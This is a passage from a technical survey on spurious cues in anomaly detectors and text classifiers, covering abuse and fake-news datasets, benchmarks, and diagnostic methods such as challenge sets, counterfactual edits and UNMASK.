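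Normal data can also supply spurious cues. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, argue that this is especially likely when a detector trains on normal examples alone, because it can treat any incidental feature they share as part of what makes them normal. They give the example of a bank whose customers mostly make payments during business hours. A detector may learn to rely on the time, and then pass a fraudulent payment at noon and flag an honest one at night. The DARPA detectors had made this kind of error when they learned the artificial regularity of the simulated traffic.

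Carvalho and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on pictures of birds, with water birds as the normal examples and land birds as the anomalies. Of the water birds in the training data, 3,498 appeared against land and only 184 against water. All the detectors did noticeably worse when every test picture had a water background. The researchers then added a penalty for representing normal examples differently depending on their environment, an approach also tried in ordinary classification. On water backgrounds, the penalty raised AUROC by 5% to 15%, almost to the level on land backgrounds. On tissue images from hospitals not in the training data, the gain was 2% to 8%.

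To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which environment each training example came from. For email, that could be the mailbox or company. The method also aligns only normal examples, because it has no others. Carvalho and colleagues expect this to be enough when being an anomaly doesn't affect an example's style. That condition may not hold for spam, since Graham found that bright red text was good evidence of it.

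### What text benchmarks measure

The experiments so far used images, satellite readings and network or radio data. Text benchmarks add evidence on detectors trained only on normal text, but they rarely test whether examples of one type of anomaly help to find another. Researchers have usually built these benchmarks by taking a dataset with several classes and reducing the number of examples in some classes, which then serve as anomalies. Bejan, Manolache and Popescu (2023), in *AD-NLP*, warn that this can produce detectors that are biased towards particular anomalies and fail in more complicated cases.

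Their own benchmark covers unusual topics, ungrammatical sentences, metaphors and changes of style, across seven datasets. They trained each detector on one class and treated all others as anomalies. DATE, a language model trained to detect replaced words, had an average AUROC of 0.90 on news topics but only 0.58 on song genres and 0.57 on ungrammatical sentences. On metaphors it scored 0.51, close to chance, while an older method based on word meanings scored 0.77.

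Results also varied greatly with the choice of normal class. DATE's AUROC was 0.998 when the normal texts were by Charles Darwin, but 0.11 when they were by Walter Scott, so DATE usually gave Scott's texts higher anomaly scores than other authors' texts. The older method scored 0.91 on the Scott task. Bejan and colleagues don't know the reason, but they found that the neural detectors reacted to subject vocabulary, authors' habits and punctuation. In a collection of botany books, for example, "ship" and "cars" raised the anomaly score. Those words are reasonable evidence that a passage is not about botany, but they would be poor evidence of fraud in a company's mail.

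Cao and colleagues combined eight embedding models, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, with eight detectors that used no labels. Spam formed compact groups away from normal messages, and even a small embedding model was enough to find it, apparently because of web addresses, gibberish and repetition. Hateful and offensive posts were scattered among the normal ones, which helps explain the low scores for them. A post with ordinary wording can be offensive because of its target or its place in a conversation, so distance from normal text is of little help in detecting it.

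A source cue may partly explain the good results on spam. The emails come from the Enron datasets, so a detector could have found the spam partly because it wasn't Enron mail, even though Cao and colleagues used no labels.

Normal-only detectors also tend to need labelled anomalies, if only to help developers choose between them. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, note that no embedding model is best on every dataset, and that developers can't easily tell in advance which detector will suit a given dataset. Finding the best combination of embedding model and detector means trying them all, and comparing the results requires labelled anomalies. If those anomalies come from one campaign, developers may choose a detector that favours that campaign, even though training never used the labels. Liu and colleagues propose combining several embedding models using weights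 learned from normal data, which reduces the need to choose.

### Seen and unseen types in a 2026 benchmark

The largest recent comparison is *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 700,000 experiments with 36 methods on tables, images, text and video. On the text datasets, labels made a large difference. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of anomalies in the test data.

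| Detector | 1% of anomalies labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 0.105 | 0.225 | 0.503 | 0.726 |
| DevNet, designed for few labelled anomalies | 0.272 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.705 |
| CatBoost, a general classifier built from decision trees | 0.143 | 0.317 | 0.568 | 0.686 |

The median detector without labels scored 0.093. Deep SAD therefore gained almost nothing from the first 1% of labels, while DevNet roughly tripled that score. But the labelled and test anomalies came from the same datasets, so the scores measure only how much labels help with familiar anomalies.

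Yao and colleagues separated known from unknown anomaly types, but only on tabular data. They measured how far each type lay from the centre of the normal data, trained on some types and gradually raised the share of unknown types in the test. When the known anomalies were far from normal and the unknown ones near, DevNet and two similar specialised methods performed best at first, but they lost their lead as unknown types became more common and fell behind general classifiers at moderate shares. On one dataset, DevNet gave high anomaly scores only in narrow regions around the known anomalies and scores near zero to the unknown ones. When the known anomalies were near normal, the specialised methods trailed even before any unknown types appeared.

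Detectors that mainly modelled normal data were steadier but generally weak, often no better than methods that used no labels. As the share of unknown anomaly types rose, these detectors improved only when those types were very different from normal data and therefore easy to spot.

These results partly support Görnitz and colleagues, since detectors that fitted the known anomalies closely did miss new ones. But the methods that held up best were CatBoost and tabular foundation models (general classifiers already trained on many other tables), not models of normal data. Both used the labelled anomalies and treated all unlabelled examples as normal, and they remained competitive even when most test anomalies were of unknown types. Yao and colleagues think prior training, or the combination of many decision trees, may produce less narrow boundaries. The results weaken the general claim that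 classification is unsuitable for new anomalies, at least for tabular data.

Tabular foundation models had a smaller advantage on data with many features, such as text embeddings, so the ranking may not hold for text. More direct evidence has to come from text detectors trained on one type of anomaly and tested on another. Researchers have since run such tests with different types of lie.

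## Keywords, authors and publishers in detectors of abuse and false news, 2018 to 2021

Studies of online abuse and false news had already tested text detectors on new authors, publishers or datasets. The way researchers collected and labelled the data had left spurious cues in it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so 10,000 random tweets would contain about 10 to 300 examples. To find more, researchers searched for keywords or chose heated topics. News researchers saved work by giving every article the label of its publisher.

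### Keyword sampling

Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple text classifier on each of six datasets. The compilers of three datasets had used "boosted random sampling", taking a random sample and adding posts likely to be abusive, such as those by users blocked for personal attacks. The compilers of the other three had used search terms or picked Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse, which Wiegand and colleagues call biased sampling.

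The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the abusive and normal classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A detector that gives every post the same label scores below 50.

| Training data | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1, same dataset | F1, the other five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Boosted random | 77% | 88 | 60 to 86 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 76% | 87 | 61 to 85 |
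| Razavi (mixed) | Boosted random | 65% | 83 | 60 to 73 |
| Warner (mixed) | Biased | 51% | 72 | 49 to 62 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Biased | 44% | 81 | 53 to 62 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Biased | 33% | 70 | 56 to 69 |

Abuse that contains no abusive words, such as a calmly stated stereotype, should be harder to detect, and the scores within each dataset mostly fit that expectation. The Waseem data, the most widely used collection at the time, is an exception. More than half of its abusive tweets contain no abusive word, yet the classifier scored 81.

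To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with the abusive label:

PMI(word, abusive) = log [P(abusive | word) / P(abusive)]

In the Founta data, the top ten words were all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem data, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The search had collected many sexist tweets about women as football commentators and hardly any other tweets about football. The Warner data had a similar problem with the word "Jew". Almost 80% of the word's 256 mentions were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all posts were abusive.

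The researchers then gave the detector trained on the Waseem data 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but at most 5% were abusive, so its false positive rate was at least 68%. Removing 25 such topic words from the Waseem data lowered the score within the dataset from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 original search terms lowered it to 76.3. Most of the score therefore did not depend on these words, though Wiegand and colleagues warn that the dataset contains other biased words.

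The Waseem detector lost its advantage on other datasets. Some of the losses in the table may have a different cause, because the datasets come from different websites and their compilers did not all define abuse the same way. However, the Kaggle and Founta detectors scored about 85 on each other's data even though the two datasets come from different websites, probably because swear words are common in the abuse in both.

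### Identity words

A dataset can contain such cues even if nobody searched for keywords. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a detector on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled as toxic or not. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

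The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The association was real on those pages because people used the word in attacks, but it was still a poor reason to flag a comment in which somebody used the word to describe himself.

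Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity words harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, since toxic comments tend to be short. This reduced differences in the false positive rate between identity words by 29% and barely changed AUROC on ordinary comments (0.959, compared with 0.960). Adding the same number of random passages did not help. Developers using the method need to know which words to balance, and large differences remained even among the words on the list.

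### Two prolific authors

The hateful tweets in the Waseem data also came from very few authors. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. For *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete downloaded the tweets in late 2018, when some had already disappeared. Two accounts had written 65% of all the hateful tweets that remained. The researchers calculated that a rule recognising only these two accounts would have an F1 of 87%.

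Two neural detectors had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. Arango and colleagues found that the developers of both had let test tweets influence training. One team had learned its word representations from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other had copied the hateful tweets several times before the random split, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Correcting these errors reduced the scores to 73% and 80%.

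Arango and colleagues next split the data by author, so that all of an author's tweets were in either the training set or the test set. The scores fell to 44% and 35%, even though merging racist and sexist tweets into one class had made the task simpler. One detector found 15% of the hateful tweets and the other 3.5%. The test was severe because the detectors learned about hate speech largely from two people and then had to recognise it in the tweets of others. At least 85% of each class had to stay in the training data, so the most prolific racist and sexist authors were always there.

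The researchers also tried to repair the data by limiting each author to 250 tweets per class and adding 1,430 hateful tweets from another dataset. When they tested the retrained detectors on a third dataset, F1 on the hateful class rose from 21% to 53% for one detector and from 22% to 62% for the other. Arango and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but in their tables the false positive rate also rose, from 4% to 58% for the first detector and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the second. F1 averaged over both classes improved by only four and seven points. Much of the apparent gain came from flagging more tweets, hateful or not. The repair also introduced a new source cue, since every tweet added from the other dataset was hateful.

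### Labels by publisher

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues examined a similar problem in NELA, a large collection of news articles, in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021). Each article is labeled with the reliability rating of the website that published it, so some labels are wrong. For example, an accurate Daily Mail report about a lawsuit counts as unreliable because the site has a low rating, although more reputable sites published very similar reports the same day.

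The researchers compared a random split with a site-separated split, in which no website supplies both training and test articles. They then repeated the random split after shuffling the ratings among the websites, so that labels were unrelated to reliability and a detector could succeed only by recognising the site. They used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

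| Detector and input | Random split | New sites | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

With the full text, RoBERTa learned shuffled site ratings almost as well as real ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detectors were memorising sites instead of assessing reliability. The result with shuffled ratings shows that RoBERTa could memorise sites, but it may also have learned something more general from the real ratings. It scored 80.4% on new sites, well above guessing, so some of what it learned applied beyond the sites in its training data.

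The classifiers may have relied on resemblance between publishers. Accuracy on new sites varied from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites the researchers held out. For each test site, they divided its distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. By one measure of distance, this ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten sites on which RoBERTa did best and 5.8 for the ten on which it did worst. A new unreliable site is thus easier to detect if it resembles a known unreliable one than if it has a distinct style.

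Labelling each article separately avoids confusing the article with its publisher, but classifiers can then rely on keywords again. In FakeNewsNet, whose labels come from fact-checking websites, the words most typical of unreliable articles were mainly celebrity names. A linear classifier that used only the words in the title was right about 78% of the time, while a BERT model that used the title and the full article reached 81%.

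### When an author's record is evidence

An author's or publisher's record is real evidence. Somebody who has posted a thousand racist tweets will probably post another, and a website that often invents stories deserves suspicion. The organisers of a hate-speech competition declined to tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author, partly for privacy and partly because they thought detection should be about language and not users. Arango and colleagues disagreed. A platform deciding which posts to review has good reason to use an account's history, much as an email filter can use a familiar sender's address.

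This evidence doesn't help with an account that has no history. Two prolific authors wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem data. A detector that caught all of their hateful tweets and 15% of the rest would have a recall of 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 70% on that data, but only 15% on a new group of authors. Wiegand and colleagues also point out that abuse normally comes from far more than a handful of people, so even a complete record of known offenders would be less useful than this dataset suggests.

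A text classifier is also a poor way to keep a record of unreliable publishers. Zhou and colleagues note that a simple blocklist can deal with known unreliable sites, which leaves the task of judging sites with few or no labelled articles. The relevant figure in their table for that task is 80.4%, not 96.9%. People can inspect a blocklist and remove an entry, but they can't do this with a detector that has learned a publisher's style, and the detector may flag an honest newspaper with a similar layout.

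### Tests on newer detectors

Researchers have continued to collect examples of abuse by keyword. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, lists more than 50 that used this method. Keywords were an even stronger cue in the data for one detector, described in *SWE2* (2024). The researchers added random tweets to the normal class but first removed any that contained hate keywords or had a negative tone, so a filter for those keywords could not raise a false alarm on the tweets they added.

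Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, avoided selecting tweets by keyword and instead labelled 240,000 drawn at random from a single day. Publicly available detectors averaged 9.4% area under the precision-recall curve on these tweets, compared with 40% on older research datasets. Part of that gap arises because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, which by itself lowers precision. But detectors did better for languages and countries where the groups targeted in research datasets more closely matched those targeted in real tweets (correlation 0.76). Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

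*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they also still relied on identity words. One Google service flagged 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services also often missed hate speech that contained no explicit slur or threat. Google's Perspective API missed 21% of toxic posts in a dataset of mostly explicit comments, but 75% in one built around implicit hate.

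*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular news dataset in which all the real articles come from Reuters and all the false ones from other publishers. A classifier that saw only each article's subject category made no errors. Verma then removed that category, the name "Reuters" and duplicate articles, but the publishers' general style still separated the classes. A linear classifier had an F1 of 98% after this cleaning, and 93% after Verma also deleted its 1,000 most heavily weighted words.

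Verma then trained and tested on different subject categories. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from almost 1 to 0.95 for the best linear classifier and to 0.87 for DistilBERT, a small language model but the more powerful of the two. On short political claims from another dataset, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57 for all the classifiers. Those claims average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the news articles, so the change of format may explain some of the failure. Testing on later articles from the same publishers barely lowered the scores, and Zhou and colleagues had also found no clear decline over time. A test on newer data can therefore fail to reveal that a classifier relies on source cues if the sources stay the same. Verma's results do not show how well current large models judge unfamiliar publishers, since DistilBERT was the largest model in the study.

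The evidence on current models is better for hate speech. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models in September 2026. The models were given written instructions and had not been fine-tuned on a hate-speech dataset for the task. Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite, and filled each with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. They compared a model's error rate for one group with its average for the other six on the same sentences.

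The four models showed little of the bias that Dixon and colleagues had found. Their false positive rates differed little between groups when the sentences were identical except for the group mentioned. The larger differences in the full HateCheck test suite came from slurs that some groups have reclaimed, which the suite includes only for those groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, though they may have seen HateCheck's sentences in training.

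The identity word still affected which hateful sentences the models missed. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap. Hy4 Preview missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it explained that the sentence expressed personal dislike or did not target a group, but cited group membership in its explanation for at least one other group. Such explanations do not necessarily show how a model reached its answer, so Wang and Song treat them only as the model's stated criteria. The word swaps are firmer evidence of the identity word's effect because nothing else in the sentence changed.

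## Tests that show which cues a text classifier uses, 2018 to 2026

Most tests for spurious cues give less direct evidence than Wang and Song's word swaps. Many examine only the training data, which may contain cues that the classifier does not use.

Researchers developed several of these tests for natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The task doesn't involve anomalies, but it makes cues easy to spot because the right answer shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone.

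### Training on part of the input

One test is to hide the part of the input that the task is supposed to require and train a classifier on the rest. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, it scored about 53%. Paid workers had written one hypothesis for each label, and they often produced contradictions by adding "nobody" or "no". They also mentioned cats in contradictions, probably because many of the premises described photographs of dogs.

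Gururangan and colleagues then compared how well three strong models that read both sentences did on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these cues. But the easy examples may also be simpler in other ways, and a model that used only the same cues would have failed on nearly all the hard ones.

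A cue can predict the label without a classifier relying on it much. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, reduced reviews to their stop words, such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled them. BERT models trained on these words alone separated positive from negative reviews with 77.3% accuracy on Yelp and 68.7% on the film site IMDB, where guessing would score 50%. A BERT model trained on complete IMDB reviews scored 57.7% when tested on shuffled stop words. On tweets, this second model's predictions were only mildly biased towards the stop-word patterns of the film reviews, while those of a network with the same design but no pretraining were much more strongly biased.

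A poor score from a classifier that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that the data are free of spurious cues either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng and colleagues (2019) planted one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the label could be determined only from the two words together. In the extreme version of their dataset, a classifier that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding them, even though one that saw a single sentence could do no better than chance.

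The same test works on anomaly detectors. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined a recording of an attack on internet-connected household devices, on which a detector made of several neural networks had an AUROC of 0.968. The detector used 115 features. They tried a simple rule that used only the number of packets in the last ten seconds and flagged unusually high or low counts, and it had an AUROC of 0.998. Harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, which made the attack far easier to detect than it would be on a real network. The neural networks' high score is therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect attacks on a real network, though the result does not show that they relied on packet counts.

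Text written by language models can also contain spurious cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on examples written by language models too. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' examples share cues. A developer who trains a classifier on phishing emails from one language model and tests it on emails from another may therefore not have an independent test.

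### A statistical test for single words

A developer can also search the training data for suspicious words directly. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), as Wiegand and colleagues did for abusive posts. PMI takes no account of how often a word occurs, so a word that appears once, in an anomaly, gets the highest possible value. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that does:

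z = (p − p<sub>0</sub>) / √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) / n)

For an anomaly detector, n is the number of texts that contain the word, p is the share of those texts that are anomalies, and p<sub>0</sub> is the share of anomalies in the whole dataset. The denominator is how much p would vary by chance, which shrinks as n grows. In the invoice example, 100 of the 1,100 emails are anomalies, so p<sub>0</sub> is 0.091.

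| Feature | n | p | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Invoice" | 100 | 0.90 | 2.29 | 28.1 |
| The credential request that doesn't fit the sender | 100 | 0.80 | 2.17 | 24.7 |
| A word found in one anomaly and nowhere else | 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3.2 |

Testing thousands of words will produce some high z values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words in SNLI and an overall error rate of 1%, the threshold is a z of about 5. The one-off word falls below this threshold, although the formula is unreliable for so few occurrences. "Invoice" and the credential request are far above it. The test detects association but cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a general sign of abnormality.

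The test also detects associations too weak to stand out in a PMI ranking. SNLI has three equally common labels, so a word that appears 10,000 times passes the threshold if 36% of its examples have the same label. The words "for" and "to" had the highest values for the neutral label.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words affect a trained model by giving it single words without context. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it to the 50 least associated. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, and the researchers warn that a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

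Collecting more data in the same way does not weaken a cue. Suppose a word is equally common in both classes, but the people collecting examples discard a share r of the normal texts that contain it. Anomalies then make up 1 / (2 − r) of the remaining texts with the word, or 55.6% instead of 50% if r is 20%. The expected z-statistic for the difference from 50% is 1.1 with 100 such texts and 11 with 10,000. The bias is the same size in both cases, but it is easier to detect in the larger dataset, and a classifier trained on that dataset is more likely to use it.

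### Whether a single word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues used the test to support the strong claim that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. They therefore consider every association between a word and a label spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, because of negation or sarcasm, and a competent reader would not judge by that word alone. They accept that "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately, but they object that a model can then score well without the ability that the dataset was meant to measure.

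Eisenstein replied that a label can be associated with a feature yet invariant to it, meaning that changing the feature would not change the label. In the pizza example, the label is associated with the dish, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not turn praise into criticism.

A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of all favourable reviews read "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable ones read "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". Each of these words is equally common in both classes, so its expected z is zero, yet changing any one of them reverses the meaning. A word's z therefore isn't enough to show that the word is irrelevant or spurious. Eisenstein also showed that all associations vanish only when every such choice is perfectly balanced, which hardly ever happens in a realistic language. Under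 Gardner and colleagues' standard, nearly every word in nearly every dataset would therefore count as spurious.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, objected to one remedy for spurious cues, which is to balance the data until no single word predicts the label. They imagined four training texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word is balanced, but a model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn. They also argued that a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, even though these are sometimes wrong.

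Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for an anomaly detector, because the developer of a mail filter wants to catch fraud rather than measure understanding, and welcomes any word that reliably marks fraud. A person has to judge which changes to an email would affect whether it is fraudulent. The email in the invoice example would still be fraudulent if it said "bill" instead of "invoice", but it would probably be harmless if the request for a password came from someone entitled to make it.

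### Edits that change one thing

Once someone has judged which features of a text should matter, edited texts can show whether a classifier's predictions match that judgement. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) describe two such tests in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. An invariance test changes a feature that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the true label and checks that the prediction changes too.

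The naive Bayes detector from the invoice example fails both tests. Replacing "invoice" with "bill" in the familiar fraud lowers its score from 99.7% to 29%, so the detector misses it. Removing the improper request and keeping "invoice" lowers the score only to 65%, so the detector still flags the email even though it is now harmless.

Tests with edited examples have corrected some conclusions drawn from classifiers that see only part of the input. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. Models trained on both sentences often changed their answers to match the new premise, even when the hypothesis contained a strong cue for the old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial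 Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

Removing a cue can also show that a classifier relies on it without needing it. Arp and colleagues studied two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using 1,632 files from a programming contest. Many contestants pasted their own template into every file, including parts they never used. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level, so the programs could have relied on coding style from the start.

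Changing only the cue is difficult. Deleting a word can make a sentence shorter or ungrammatical, and the classifier may react to that instead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of automated judges that locate the error in an AI agent's work, avoids some of this by moving a cue elsewhere in the record without moving the error. It also measures accuracy after the move, because a judge that depends on a cue may still not choose the cue's new position as the location of the error.

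### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a test set in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

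They wrote sentence templates for this assumption and two narrower versions of it, and generated 30,000 examples, half of which contradicted the assumption being tested. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting absurd sentences. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the assumption held. When it did not hold, most scores were below 10%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so results this far below chance are good evidence that the models were following something close to the suspected rule.

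Accuracy varied across the types of example in these averages. BERT correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object. A challenge set also tests only the cues its designers thought of, so a model that passes may be using a different one.

Zhou and colleagues, who reversed the pattern of the word "honestly" in their emotion data, used the same method to find a cue that no single word carries. They added a sentence saying where the author wrote the text. The stronger the emotion, the more likely this sentence was to name a country rather than a city. The test texts named countries and cities that never appeared in training. BERT was right 91.5% of the time when the pattern held and 33.7% when it was reversed, so it had learned to distinguish countries from cities rather than memorize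 names. A word-by-word test would have treated each of the 210 place names in the training data as a separate cue.

### Attribution scores

Attribution can suggest a cue when nobody has one in mind. It divides a classifier's score among the words of the text to show which contributed most. In a linear classifier, the learned weights give this division directly. For neural networks, some methods trace the output back through the layers.

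Arp and colleagues applied one of these to VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in computer code. They recorded the ten most important tokens in each piece of code. A placeholder for a number was among them in 71% of cases and an opening bracket in 61%. They had already noticed that certain buffer sizes (the amount of memory set aside for data) occurred almost only in safe code. The size 32, for example, appeared 116 times, 115 of them in safe code. They concluded that the network relied on combinations of such accidental features.

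The scores alone are weaker evidence than this suggests. Brackets are common in both safe and flawed code, and the network often could not have used the buffer size, because its input had placeholders instead of numbers. Attribution shows which tokens mattered but not how the network used them. A second experiment supports the conclusion better. A linear classifier that used only runs of three tokens caught 96.3% of the flaws, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false positive rate, so detecting the flaws in this dataset evidently didn't require following a program's logic.

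### Naming the source

To check for source cues, a developer can train a classifier to predict which dataset, website or mailbox each text came from. If it does much better than chance, an anomaly detector could use the source too. In one such test, a linear classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from. The result is easiest to interpret when all the texts are normal, because the classifier may otherwise recognise a source that contains only anomalies by the anomalies themselves.

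The next step is to remove the difference in source and measure how much the detector's performance drops. Arp and colleagues did this for detectors of malicious Android apps. Researchers often assemble training data from a large archive in which most harmless apps come from Google's store and most malicious ones from Chinese stores. With 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, one detector had a recall of 96.4% and a second had 88.3%. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, recall was 84.6% for the first and 73.4% for the second. The first detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

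The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards "harmless", which is direct evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise Google's app store. This may not explain the whole loss of recall, since malicious apps that get into the store could also be better disguised.

### How often security research checks

These cases accompany a survey by Arp and colleagues of 30 papers from the previous ten years of four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers. In others they could not tell, because the developers had not tried to explain their classifier's decisions. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so the true share among the 30 is probably higher, but the researchers chose the papers as representative examples, not at random.

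Arp and colleagues found sampling bias, a frequent cause of spurious cues, at least partly present in 90% of the papers they reviewed. They recommend stating a detector's purpose in advance, then using attribution to check that what it has learned fits that purpose. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises reading Arp and colleagues' list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

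### UNMASK

Each of these tests needs a person to think of the cue, write the edits or interpret the scores. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated most of this work in *UNMASK*. They showed a language model 5,000 examples from MultiNLI, in small batches and without labels, and asked it for surface patterns that were not logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model also wrote a one-line computer expression that is true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

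The model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates left 395, checking and repairing the expressions left 301, and merging patterns that picked out similar examples left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then split the examples into two halves and kept only patterns significantly associated with a label in both. They grouped patterns that tended to occur together and selected the ten with the best combination of strength and frequency. Several were familiar, including three forms of word overlap associated with entailment, and negation associated with contradiction.

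The remaining steps tested trained classifiers. The researchers first took examples where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, and checked whether the classifier predicted that label unusually often. They then had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. They used the expression to confirm that the pattern was gone, and a second language model to check the meaning. They counted a pattern as a cue the classifier used if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label. In the researchers' audit of 100 accepted edits, the right answer was unchanged in 94.

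BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa on six. Removing negation from the hypothesis, for instance, lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 percentage points. Neither model was shown to use the pattern that pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it had the strongest association with its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that association does not guarantee use, but the test may have had too few examples, since the pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions. Its average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for some confirmed patterns.

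On film reviews, the procedure found strongly associated words such as "awesome" and "stupid", but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed the final step. This is the expected result if the classifier responds to meaning, because an edit that keeps a review negative has to replace one negative word with another.

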